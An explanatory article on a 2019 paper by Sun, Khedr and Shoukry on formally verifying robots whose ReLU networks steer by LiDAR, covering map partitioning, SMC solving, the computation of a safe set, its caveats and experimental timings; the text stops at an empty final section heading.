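# Formal verification of robots steered by neural networks and LiDAR: the 2019 paper by Sun, Khedr and Shoukry

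## The problem in 2018: a verified network does not make a safe robot

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2019) is a paper by Xiaowu Sun, Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry, then all at the University of Maryland, College Park. They presented it in Montreal in April 2019 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems and control. It concerns a robot that senses its surroundings with LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to whatever each of its laser beams hits. A neural network turns those distances into movement commands. The authors wanted a method that takes the trained network, the map and the robot's equations of motion, and computes a set of starting states from which the robot provably never hits anything.

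A neural network is a function built in layers from many small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights and constants. The networks in this paper use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is therefore in one of two phases, active or inactive, and is linear in each. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is an affine map, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The difficulty is that a network with $M$ ReLUs has $2^M$ possible combinations of phases, which is already more than four billion for 32 units.

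Sun and colleagues sort earlier efforts to establish trust in such networks into testing, falsification and formal verification. In testing, engineers run the network on many inputs, chosen to exercise as many of its units as possible. Falsification searches for failures in the whole system. A simulator builds a 3D scene, and a search program varies the positions of objects or the brightness of lights until the machine violates its specification. Both methods can find faults, but neither can show that there are none, because the inputs vary continuously and engineers can try only finitely many of them. Formal verification uses a proof that covers every input in a range at once.

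### A robot, a wall and one laser beam

Proof about what, though? Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall with a single beam pointing ahead. The reading is the distance $d$ to the wall in metres. At each time step the network turns $d$ into a movement $u$, the robot advances $u$ metres, and the next reading is $d' = d - u$. Now suppose someone proves that for every reading from 0 to 10 metres, the network outputs a movement between 0 and 1 metre. Here are two networks, each with a single ReLU, for which that theorem is true:

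- $u = \max(0,\ 0.1d)$
- $u = \max(0,\ 1 - 0.1d)$

Under the first network, the robot slows down as it approaches the wall. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so it never arrives. Under the second network, the robot speeds up. From 5 metres, the readings run 4.5, 3.95, 3.35, 2.68, 1.95, 1.14 and 0.26, and the robot hits the wall on the eighth step. The proven bound is the same for both networks, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

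The network's output moves the robot, which changes the next sensor reading, which determines the next output. This cycle of sensor, controller and robot is called the closed loop, and closed-loop verification means proving a property of the whole cycle.

Proving a different bound, that $u < d$ for every positive reading, would have established safety. But choosing that bound requires knowing how the robot moves and what the beam measures, and the bound is no longer enough once the robot has momentum. A LiDAR image depends on the robot's position, not its speed, so the same reading produces the same command at walking pace and at full speed, though perhaps only the slow robot can still stop.

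### The problem as Sun and colleagues posed it

The map, or workspace, is a convex polygon $\mathcal{W}$ in the plane with polygonal obstacles $O_1, \dots, O_o$ inside it. The robot must stay clear of the obstacles and of the map's own edge. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers: the position, written $\zeta(x)$, and whatever else the motion depends on, such as velocity. Time runs in steps, and at each step

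$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)} + B u^{(t)},$$

where $u$ is the command and $A$ and $B$ are known matrices. Some robots with nonlinear motion fit as well, namely those whose equations become linear after a suitable change of variables or an inner control loop.

The scanner sends out $N$ beams, evenly spaced around a full circle, at angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. Beam $i$ returns $r_i(x)$, the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle or outer wall in direction $\theta_i$. A processing step turns each distance into a pair of coordinates,

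$$d_i(x) = \left(r_i(x)\cos\theta_i,\ r_i(x)\sin\theta_i\right),$$

which is the point the beam hits, as measured from the robot. The $N$ pairs together make the LiDAR image $d(x)$, a list of $2N$ numbers. The network takes in this image and passes it through $L$ layers of ReLUs:

$$h^1 = \max(0,\ W^0 d(x) + w^0), \quad \dots, \quad u = W^L h^L + w^L.$$

Training is finished, so the weights $W$ and constants $w$ are fixed. A trajectory is safe if at every step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the position lies in the workspace and outside every obstacle. The task is to compute a set $X_{\text{safe}}$ of starting states from which every trajectory is safe.

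This statement simplifies the problem in several ways. The scanner's heading never changes, so the beams always point in the same directions, as on a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant, the example given in the paper. The readings carry no noise, although Sun, Khedr and Shoukry say that bounded noise would fit into the framework. Safety depends only on the robot's position at each time step, with no condition on its path between steps. However, the guarantee holds for all time, which several rival methods did not offer.

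### What existed by April 2019

Most work on verifying neural networks dealt with the network alone and aimed to determine which outputs it could produce from a given region of inputs. One method is mixed-integer programming, which states the problem as linear constraints and allows some variables to be only 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable for its phase, and an optimiser looks for an input that breaks the property being verified. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used this method on three-layer networks in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, and found that the number of binary variables was one of the main factors in performance.

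*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

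Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The inputs include the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and the outputs are scores for advisories such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". They proved that 42 of the networks never produce the advisory "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing. They also found an input that violated a third property, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulations.

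These theorems concern only the advice the network gives. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision, and left that question to a future combination of their method with others.

The solvers that verify a neural network usually cannot also handle the aircraft or robot it controls. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019), a paper at the same conference as Sun's, explains that these solvers work with linear constraints, and most machines do not move linearly. It allows an exception for special cases such as discrete-time linear systems. The robot of Sun and colleagues is such a system, and their method depends on this property.

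By then, a few groups had begun to verify the full loop of network and robot. The most direct approach uses the reachable set, meaning all the states a system can get to from given starting states. Computing this set exactly is usually impractical, so the approach relies on an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. The system is safe if the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region. An overlap is inconclusive, because the real system may never enter the states in it.

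Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, alternated between analyzing the network and analyzing the plant (the machine under control). From the current set of states, they computed the set of possible measurements and divided it into boxes. They passed each box through the network layer by layer, keeping the lowest and highest value of every unit. This gave a set of possible commands, which they fed into the plant's equations to get the next set of states. They repeated these steps until a chosen final time.

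The weakness of this scheme is that it does not record which command belongs to which state. In the wall example, if the robot starts anywhere from 1 to 10 metres away, the harmless network, $u = \max(0, 0.1d)$, gives commands from 0.1 to 1. A calculation that keeps only these two ranges must allow for a robot at 1 metre that moves 1 metre, so it cannot rule out a crash on the first step, even though the real robot at 1 metre moves 10 centimetres. Finer boxes do not help here, since the range of commands is already exact. Xiang and Johnson demonstrated the scheme on a small example: a linear system with two state variables, a network with five hidden units and random weights, and a horizon of ten time steps.

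Ivanov and colleagues analyzed the network and the plant together instead of separately. Their networks used the sigmoid, the smooth S-shaped function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, or the related function tanh. The sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. If a variable $g$ starts at 0.5 and follows $\dot g = z\,g(1-g)$ for one unit of artificial time, it ends at $\sigma(z)$. Each layer of the network can therefore become one mode of a hybrid system, a model that follows differential equations within each mode and jumps between modes. Combining this with a hybrid model of the plant gives a single system that existing reachability software can analyze.

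They tried it on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. They proved that the car gets up the hill with a score of at least 90 from nearly the whole range of starting positions. In the small range where the proof failed, they found a starting position that scored 88. They also proved that a quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps, which keeps it clear of nearby obstacles. For this proof they split the square of starting positions into 16 pieces, the slowest of which took almost an hour to verify.

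A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. It is a function $B$ of the state that is at most zero on all the starting states, positive on all the unsafe ones, and decreasing along the motion wherever it equals zero. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, $B$ would have to rise through zero, which it cannot do because it is decreasing there. The guarantee therefore has no time limit. Finding such a function is hard. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) guessed one from simulated runs and had a solver check it. When the check failed, they simulated from the point of failure and guessed again. Their example was a car following a straight line at constant speed. The method handled networks of up to 1,000 hidden units, taking about two and a half minutes for the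 largest, though some smaller ones took over ten minutes.

So closed-loop proofs existed, some for networks with far more than five units. But each network received the machine's state, or something very close to it, as if measured perfectly. Xiang and Johnson's network received one linear measurement of the state and a reference signal. The Mountain Car network received position and velocity, the quadrotor's received position and velocity relative to the plan, and the one in Tuncali's car received the car's distance from the line and its angle to it. Any obstacles appeared in the property to prove, not in the network's input.

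With LiDAR, the network's input depends on the walls around the robot. All three frameworks in principle let the network read some function of the state, and Verisig was later tried on a LiDAR-steered car. But the LiDAR function is awkward to handle because its value can jump. As the robot moves past the corner of an obstacle, a beam that was hitting the obstacle 2 metres away may suddenly reach a wall 8 metres away.

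### Why these authors took it on

Sun and colleagues begin with the worry that AI was taking control of physical machines faster than anyone was studying its safety, and they cite Wikipedia's list of autonomous car fatalities for the deaths this had already caused. They argue that work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) had made learning more robust without guaranteeing anything about the resulting decisions. They call input-output checks of networks "simplistic" as a measure of a physical system's safety, and add that there was no widely accepted mathematical definition of correct behaviour for a neural network. Verifying the closed loop eases this last difficulty, at least for a robot among obstacles, because "never hit one" is easy to state mathematically.

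Sun, Khedr and Shoukry justify their focus on LiDAR by arguing that a main reason for using neural networks in robots is their ability to process rich sensor signals, from cameras as well as laser scanners. That seems right to me about the field's priorities, and it makes the earlier examples somewhat less relevant, because an engineer can write a decent controller by hand for a car whose distance and angle to a line are already known. Their October 2018 preprint (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) also gave a concrete setting, imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy the commands of an expert who drives the robot.

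Shoukry also brought a suitable tool, a solving method called satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC). In SMC, a Boolean solver generates yes-or-no choices and a convex optimiser tests whether any numbers fit them. Shoukry and five colleagues published the method at HSCC in 2017 and in a longer article in 2018. Three of those colleagues were George Pappas, Sanjit Seshia and Paulo Tabuada, with whom Shoukry held a joint postdoctoral post at Berkeley, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania. The post followed a 2015 doctorate at UCLA on attacks against computer-controlled physical systems, according to the website of the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab, which Shoukry directed at Maryland. Pappas is also an author of Verisig, and Seshia had worked on falsification.

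ReLU networks suit this division of labour because each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the network and the robot's motion are both linear. The LiDAR image is not an affine function of the robot's position across the whole map, so Sun and colleagues divided the map into regions where it is, which they called imaging-adapted partitions.

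## How the method works, from laser beams to a safe set

The method starts by finding these regions. One beam and one wall are enough to show how.

### Cutting up the map

Take a map 18 metres wide and 12 metres deep, with coordinates measured from its lower left corner. A rectangular obstacle stands against the lower edge, and its left face is a wall from (10, 0) to (10, 8). One of the scanner's beams points at 45 degrees, up and to the right. A robot at $(p, q)$, to the left of the wall, is $10-p$ metres from it measured straight across. At 45 degrees the beam climbs as far as it travels across, so it hits the wall at $(10,\ q+10-p)$. The processed reading is this point as measured from the robot:

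$$(10-p,\ 10-p).$$

From (5, 2), for example, the beam hits (10, 7) and the reading is (5, 5). The formula is affine in the robot's position, but it applies only where the beam hits this wall. The wall ends at a height of 8 metres, so $q+10-p$ can be at most 8, which means that $q-p$ can be at most $-2$. (The hit point must also be at height 0 or above, which is true everywhere to the left of the wall.)

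At (5, 3) the beam just touches the corner at (10, 8). If the robot moves up slightly, the beam clears the obstacle and reaches the upper edge of the map, and the reading jumps from (5, 5) to about (9, 9). The formula there is $(12-q,\ 12-q)$, which is also affine. The border between the two formulas is the line $q = p-2$, which follows the beam backwards from the corner (10, 8), down and to the left, to the lower edge of the map at (2, 0).

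Sun and colleagues draw such a trace for every beam angle from every vertex of the map and its obstacles, stopping each one at the first obstacle or outer wall. The traces and the obstacle edges together cut the map into polygons. While the robot moves within one polygon, each beam keeps hitting the same edge. A beam can switch edges only by passing over a vertex, and at that moment the robot is on a trace, and therefore on the polygon's border. An imaging-adapted partition is a region where, for each beam, the points it hits from all positions in the region form a single line segment.

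In such a region $R$, the reading of beam $k$ is

$$d_k(x) = P_{k,R}\,\zeta(x) + Q_{k,R},$$

where $P_{k,R}$ is a constant matrix and $Q_{k,R}$ a constant vector. Sun and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their preprint. Let $a$ and $b$ be the ends of the segment that the beam hits. The hit point is $z = (1-\nu)a + \nu b$ for some $\nu$ between 0 and 1. It also lies on the beam, so the slope from the robot to $z$ must be $\tan\theta_k$ (vertical beams need a separate formula). Since $a$, $b$ and $\theta_k$ are constants, solving for $\nu$ gives an affine function of the robot's position, and the reading $z - \zeta(x)$ is then affine as well. In the example, $\nu = (10-p+q)/8$, which is 7/8 at (5, 2). The preprint's printed formula for $P_{k,R}$ has a misplaced bracket, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

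Sun and colleagues then find where the traces and edges cross. Testing every pair of $M$ segments would take about $M^2/2$ tests, so they use a textbook algorithm called plane sweep, which moves an imaginary horizontal line down the map and keeps a left-to-right list of the segments the line cuts. Two segments become neighbours in this list before they cross, so the algorithm tests only neighbours. The list changes only where a segment starts or ends or where two segments cross, and a search tree keeps each update fast. The running time is $O(M\log M + I\log M)$, where $I$ is the number of crossings. A second search then follows the segments from crossing to crossing, always taking the rightmost turn, and each closed loop it finds outlines a region.

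With $N$ beams and $V$ vertices there are at most $NV$ traces. These are line segments, so any two cross at most once, and the number of regions grows roughly with the square of $NV$ at worst. The paper overstates this growth by describing it as exponential in the number of beams and vertices.

The regions must also be convex, because the solver accepts only convex constraints. Three evenly spaced beams are enough to ensure this, because neighbouring traces from a vertex are then 120 degrees apart and split any corner that would otherwise point into a region.

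All of this requires the scanner to keep its heading. If the robot turned by an angle $\varphi$, the distance along the example beam would be $(10-p)/\cos(45^\circ+\varphi)$. From (5, 2), the distance before the turn is 7.07 metres. Turning 5 degrees to the left adds 0.71 metres, while turning 5 degrees to the right subtracts 0.54, so the reading is not an affine function of the heading. The traces would also turn with the robot, and the regions would no longer be fixed. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, needed a formula of this kind for a racing car that steers by LiDAR. They point out that when a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the heading becomes a large uncertainty in the distance.

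### A graph of possible moves

Sun and colleagues divide the map into regions, and each of the state's other coordinates, such as velocity, into intervals of a chosen width $\epsilon$. Each combination of one region and one interval for each of the other coordinates is a node of a finite graph. For example, if the velocity in each of two directions ranges from −1 to 1 metre per second and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, each region gives 4 × 4 = 16 nodes.

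An arrow from one node to another means that some state in the first leads to some state in the second in one time step. The algorithm begins with an arrow between every two nodes and deletes each one it can prove impossible. If a test never finishes, its arrow stays in place, which is the safe default.

A map with a thousand regions and 16 nodes per region would give 256 million ordered pairs of nodes to test. Most of these pairs are far apart on the map, so the algorithm tries to rule out many at once. It divides the map a second time using the traces of only a few "primary" beams, which gives larger regions that each contain many of the small ones. For each starting node, it first tests whether the robot can reach a given large region. If not, it deletes the arrows from the starting node to every node inside that region. Otherwise, it tests those nodes one by one. The starting region still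 has to be a small one, because the formula for the LiDAR image holds only within a single small region.

The finished graph is related to the robot by a simulation relation. This means that every state of the robot belongs to some node, and whenever the robot can go from one state to another in one step, an arrow leads from the first state's node to the second's. Every real trajectory therefore follows a path through the graph, but the graph may also contain paths that the robot cannot follow.

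### Testing one move

To follow a test through, give the example robot a small controller. The robot has no momentum, and at each step it moves $u$ metres to the right. Write $c = 10-p$ for the first number in the beam's reading, which is also the distance to the wall measured straight across. The network has two ReLUs, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ c-3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 1-c), \qquad u = \tfrac12 h_1 + h_2.$$

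While the wall is more than 3 metres away, each step covers half the distance to the 3-metre mark. Between 3 metres and 1 metre from the wall, the robot stands still. Within 1 metre, $h_2$ becomes active and drives the robot into the wall, a fault that might remain after training.

Suppose the traces of other beams cut out three boxes in a row, all between 1 and 2 metres up the map. The far box runs from $p=4$ to $p=6$, the middle box from 6 to 8, and the near box from 8 to the wall at 10. Each box includes its left edge but not its right. Can the robot get from the far box to the near box in one step?

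Sun and colleagues turn such a question into a formula. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable $b$, true for active and false for inactive, and a number $t$ for its input. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

- **Regions:** the state $x$ lies in the starting node and the next state $x'$ in the destination.
- **Motion:** $x' = Ax + Bu$.
- **LiDAR image:** $d_k = P_{k,R}\,\zeta(x) + Q_{k,R}$ for every beam $k$, where $R$ is the starting region.
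- **Network layers:** the trained weights and constants give each $t$ from the layer before, and $u$ from the last layer.
- **ReLU phases:** if $b$ is true, then $h=t$ and $t\ge 0$; if $b$ is false, then $h=0$ and $t<0$.

Once every $b$ has a value, a convex optimiser can quickly check the rest of the formula. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *SMC*, call a formula of this type monotone because none of its convex constraints is negated. A negated constraint would be hard for a convex optimiser to handle, since the points that violate a convex constraint generally form a non-convex set. They proved that any formula that reduces to finitely many convex problems can be written in monotone form.

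For the move from the far box to the near box, the solver might proceed as follows:

1. The Boolean solver proposes that both ReLUs are inactive. In the far box $c$ is more than 4, so the input to $h_1$ is more than 1 and $h_1$ can't be inactive. The solver adds the rule "$h_1$ is active", which halves the number of assignments left.
2. It proposes that both are active. For $h_2$ to be active, $c$ would have to be 1 or less. The solver adds "$h_2$ is inactive".
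3. It proposes the only remaining assignment, with $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive. The next position is then $p' = \tfrac12 p + 3.5$, which is below 6.5, but the near box begins at 8.

No assignment is left, so the move is impossible and the algorithm deletes the arrow.

After each failure, the optimiser returns an explanation called an irreducibly inconsistent set. Its constraints have no common solution, but would have one if any single constraint were dropped. In round 1 the set is $p<6$, $c=10-p$, $t=c-3$ and $t<0$, and it involves only the ReLU phase of $h_1$. Explanations that involve fewer phases save more work because they rule out more assignments. In a network with 32 ReLUs, an explanation that involves one phase rules out $2^{31}$ assignments, over two billion, while one that involves all 32 phases rules out a single assignment.

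In the worst case, the number of convex problems that must be solved to find a minimal explanation grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Shoukry and colleagues also offer a faster procedure. The optimiser lets every constraint be violated by some amount and minimises the total violation, which is zero exactly when a solution exists. If the total is not zero, the procedure takes the least violated constraint and adds the most violated ones, one at a time, until the set is contradictory. The number of convex problems then grows only linearly, but the explanation may be longer than necessary. Optimisers round their numbers, so the solver treats a total violation below a small tolerance as zero. As a result, a move that is only just impossible may keep its arrow.

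Mixed-integer programming could test the same moves, but it usually needs an artificial constant. To express "if $b$ is true, then $x<3$", it would use $x-3 < (1-b)K$ with some large number $K$. When $b$ is false, $x$ should be free to take any value, but Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2018) note in the longer *SMC* article that this inequality forbids $x = K+3$. In a safety proof, such an error could rule out a move the robot can actually make. A huge $K$ makes this less likely but can make the arithmetic unstable. They also report that mixed-integer solvers can be faster when the Boolean part of a problem is simple, and that SMC does better when there are many Boolean variables and constraints.

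### Pre-processing: ruling out phases once per region

Only round 3 of the example used the robot's destination. The conclusions of rounds 1 and 2 follow from the starting box, the beam and the network, so they hold for every move out of the far box.

Sun and colleagues therefore look for the reusable contradictions before testing any moves. For each region, they run the solver without the destination or the equation of motion. The robot's velocity makes no difference at this stage. They record every minimal explanation the solver produces until no assignments are left to try. This yields the combinations of phases that cannot occur in the region and the complete assignments that can. Every later test of a move out of that region includes the rule that none of the impossible combinations occurs. (The formula in the preprint lacks the negation sign this requires, and the published version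 adds it.)

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry call these impossible combinations "counterexamples". The term is a little confusing because in verification a counterexample is normally a behaviour that violates the property, such as a trajectory that ends in a crash.

For the example network, pre-processing leaves one of the four assignments in the far box. In the middle box, $c$ is between 2 and 4, so $h_2$ is always inactive and $h_1$ can be in either phase, which leaves two assignments. Two also remain in the near box, where $h_1$ is always inactive. In a network with several layers, limits on the first layer's outputs also restrict the next layer's inputs, which can rule out assignments there too.

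Reusing these results is sound because adding constraints to a problem cannot create new solutions. Phases that cannot occur together anywhere in a region still cannot occur together after adding constraints for the motion and a destination. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove the same principle for general queries about a network in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Their addition to the verifier Marabou stores impossible combinations of phases from one query and reuses them in later queries whose limits on inputs and outputs are the same or tighter, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

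### Working backwards from the obstacles

With the graph complete, the algorithm marks as unsafe every node that contains a point of an obstacle or of the map's outer edge. Call this set $F^0$. It then adds every node with an arrow into the set, and repeats:

$$F^{k} = F^{k-1} \cup \mathrm{Pre}(F^{k-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{Pre}$ stands for the nodes that have an arrow into the set. The graph is finite, so after some number of rounds nothing new is added. The set has then reached a fixed point. All the states in the remaining nodes together make up the safe set $X_{\text{safe}}$.

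In the example, the three boxes come out like this:

| Starting box | Position after one step | Arrows lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, $4 \le p < 6$ | 5.5 to 6.5 | far box, middle box | safe |
| Middle, $6 \le p < 8$ | 6.5 to 8 | middle box | safe |
| Near, $8 \le p < 10$ | 8 to 11 | near box, obstacle | unsafe |

The first round adds the near box, because a robot at $p = 9.6$ moves to 10.2, which is inside the obstacle. The next round adds neither of the other boxes, since they have no arrows to the near box or the obstacle.

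The algorithm has to accept or reject each box as a whole, so it rejects the near box even though a robot at $p=8.5$ stands still forever and never hits anything. Larger regions would make this worse. If the middle and near boxes were a single region, that region would be unsafe, and so would the far box, which has an arrow into it, even though no robot that starts in the far box ever gets past $p=7$. The graph would contain a path from the far box through the merged region to the obstacle, but the first step would end near $p=6.5$ and the second would begin beyond $p=9.5$.

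The method cannot mark an unsafe state as safe as long as the simulation relation holds. If a robot starts in some node and later hits an obstacle, its trajectory follows arrows from that node to an unsafe one. The backward search follows the same arrows in reverse and marks the starting node as unsafe. Superfluous arrows can add paths to an obstacle but cannot remove real ones, so they can only make the computed safe set smaller. The argument works for any number of steps, so the guarantee holds for all time.

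Smaller regions would recover some of the lost states but require more nodes and more tests. The regions can be split into convex pieces without losing the affine formula, because each piece is still imaging-adapted. For instance, cutting the near box at $p=9$ would separate the robots that stand still from those that crash. The published algorithm does not look for such cuts. It takes its regions from the traces and its intervals from $\epsilon$, and does not change either afterward.

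## What the paper proved and what it measured

The main theorem of Sun and colleagues is that any trajectory starting in the computed set $X_{\text{safe}}$ is safe. The proof relies on two earlier results: the partitioning algorithm covers the whole map with regions where the LiDAR image is an affine function of position, and the graph includes every move the robot can make. The second result holds only if the SMC solver never rejects a possible move.

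The theorem would still be true if $X_{\text{safe}}$ were empty. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the largest safe set, and they give no lower limit on the size of the set it finds. That set could be quite small because of how they mark unsafe nodes. Each region is a convex hull, which includes its own edges, so a region that borders an obstacle contains points of that obstacle. Read literally, the algorithm rejects every such region at the start, however far the region extends from the obstacle. (The boxes in the earlier example avoided this by leaving out their right edges.) On a coarsely divided map, the rejected regions could cover a large part of the floor.

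### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee applies to a model in which the map is exact and nothing on it moves. The model's LiDAR beams return true distances and always point in the same directions. In the preprint, Sun and colleagues list uncertain LiDAR readings as future work. The robot's motion must also be exactly linear. If an inner control loop makes it linear, the theorem assumes the loop cancels the nonlinear part perfectly.

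The robot is a single point in the model, so a robot 40 centimetres wide counts as safe even if its centre passes 10 centimetres from a corner. Marking every node within 20 centimetres of an obstacle as unsafe would be an easy fix. The LiDAR formulas would stay the same, because the beams would still hit the real walls.

The theorem does not rule out collisions between time steps. A robot that covers a metre per step can pass through a thin wall between two steps, and its trajectory still counts as safe.

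The method also assumes, less visibly, that every step keeps the robot inside the modelled state space. Suppose the graph covers velocities from −1 to 1 metre per second and the network accelerates the robot to 1.2. No node contains the new state, so no arrow leads to it, and the backward search cannot connect a later crash to the node where the robot started. The same happens if the robot jumps over the outer edge of the map in one step. Sun and colleagues exclude both cases by defining a system as one whose every step ends inside its state space. Anyone applying the method would have to check that this holds, or add an unsafe node that stands for everything outside.

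### Rounding errors

The published version adds a caveat, absent from the preprint, that the solver's floating-point arithmetic may introduce errors, which the authors did not analyse. Floating-point numbers have limited digits, so computers round results, and the order of operations can matter. In standard double precision, $(10^{20}+1)-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $(10^{20}-10^{20})+1$ gives 1. The solver's tolerance for small violations makes it keep some arrows it could have deleted, which is safe. But a large enough rounding error could also make it treat a barely possible move as impossible and wrongly delete an arrow, which can invalidate the guarantee for every node that depends on that arrow.

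The robot's computer also rounds numbers, so the network it runs may differ slightly from the one in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the size of rounding errors depends on the number format, the rounding mode and the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. According to *TAO* (2025), a network certified by a proof about real numbers can still fail when it runs in floating-point arithmetic. In networks as small as those Sun tested, these errors are probably much smaller than those in any real map or scanner. A safety margin around each region might cover them, but the method does not include one.

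### How many regions a map produces

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry ran their experiments on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 with 16 GB of memory, using an SMC solver called SatEX. They first measured how long it takes to divide the map:

| Vertices | Beams | Regions | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.015 s |
| 8 | 118 | 17,237 | 5.5 s |
| 12 | 8 | 137 | 0.028 s |
| 12 | 38 | 2,418 | 0.54 s |
| 12 | 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
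| 12 | 218 | 76,337 | 37 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

These are simple maps. A rectangular room with two rectangular obstacles already has 12 vertices.

The number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of beams, as the geometry of the traces suggests. Increasing the beams from 38 to 298, a factor of 7.8, multiplied the number of regions by 59, while an exact square law would give 61. Extra vertices made less difference. At 38 beams, going from 8 to 12 vertices raised the number of regions by 31%.

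Sun and colleagues compare their largest test with real scanners, which they say take readings at 270 laser angles. That number may come from the scanner's field of view, since Ivanov and colleagues describe a typical scan as 1,081 beams spread over 270 degrees. If the number of regions kept growing with the square of the number of beams, 1,081 beams would produce about 1.9 million regions on the same map. Based on the trend in the table, dividing the map would still take less than an hour, so this step is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

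### Pre-processing one region

The next experiment measured how long the solver takes to find every ReLU assignment that can occur in one region. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry kept the region fixed and varied the network. The counterexamples in this table are combinations of phases that the solver proved impossible:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible assignments | Counterexamples | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
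| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 1 | 202 | 191 | 897 | 227 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 s |
| 2 | 62 | 35 | 1,692 | 53 s |
| 2 | 82 | 33 | 2,685 | 108 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 s |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 319 | 5.7 s |
| 3 | 47 | 7 | 5,506 | 149 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 s |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 1,328 | 90 s |

For the smallest one-layer network, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry compare the 11 possible assignments with $2^{32}$. The network listed with 82 neurons has two layers of 40, so the neuron counts evidently include two output units, which have no ReLU. The smallest network therefore has 30 ReLUs and $2^{30}$ combinations, about 1.1 billion.

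The reduction is less surprising than even that number suggests, because within a region the LiDAR image is an affine function of the robot's two position coordinates. Each ReLU in the first layer therefore switches phase along a straight line on the map. Thirty lines divide a plane into at most $1+30+\tfrac{30\cdot 29}{2} = 466$ pieces, so this network can have at most 466 assignments in any region, and only a few of the lines cross a small region. The more informative result is how long the solver needs to find the possible assignments and prove that there are no others.

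That time depends strongly on depth. With about 100 neurons, the solver took 43 seconds for one layer and 293 seconds for two, although the number of possible assignments was similar. With 62 neurons, it took 53 seconds for two layers and three and a half hours for three. Among the three-layer networks, adding 15 neurons multiplied the time by 26, and adding another 15 multiplied it by 85.

Sun and colleagues say this is because counterexamples are more powerful when they concern early layers. This seems plausible. The input to a first-layer ReLU depends directly on the robot's position, so a contradiction may involve only one or two phases. The input to a later ReLU also depends on which earlier ones are active, so a contradiction there will often have to include those phases too, and it then rules out fewer assignments.

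They also tried eight regions with the same network, which had two layers of 40 ReLUs. The number of possible assignments ranged from 3 to 55 and was generally higher for larger regions. The time ranged from 54 to 216 seconds. The region in the table above took 108 seconds, which was about average.

### Testing one move

The last experiment measured how long it took to check whether the robot can move from one region to another, with and without the stored counterexamples. For the two-layer network with 82 neurons, the check took 2.6 seconds with the counterexamples and reached the one-hour time limit without them.

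They summarise the improvement as two to three orders of magnitude. Runs finished both with and without the counterexamples for only three of the 17 networks, where the speed-ups were about 99, 150 and 1,000 times. For the other 14, the version without counterexamples timed out, so the tests give only a minimum speed-up. This minimum is about 1,400 times for the 82-neuron network but only 19 times for the largest two-layer network, which took 194 seconds even with the counterexamples.

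These times evidently exclude pre-processing, which took 108 seconds for the 82-neuron network. With it, a single test would take just under two minutes, still far less than an hour. For the 62-neuron network with three layers, pre-processing alone took three and a half hours, so the experiment doesn't show that it saves time when testing a single move.

Pre-processing saves time when the solver reuses the results. Suppose a map has 111 regions, and the solver tests a move from one region to each of them. At 59 seconds per test, the tests for the three-layer network would take about five hours in total, including pre-processing. Without the counterexamples, they would take more than 111 hours if every test reached the time limit.

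Sun, Khedr and Shoukry also conclude that pre-processing makes the tests less sensitive to the network's architecture, but the times are too irregular to say much about that. Among the two-layer networks, the one with 142 neurons took 0.8 seconds, the one with 102 took 11 and the one with 182 took 194. The table gives one time per network and does not indicate whether the move was possible. This could affect the time, because the solver can stop at the first assignment that allows a move but must eliminate every assignment to show that the move is impossible.

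### What a complete verification would cost

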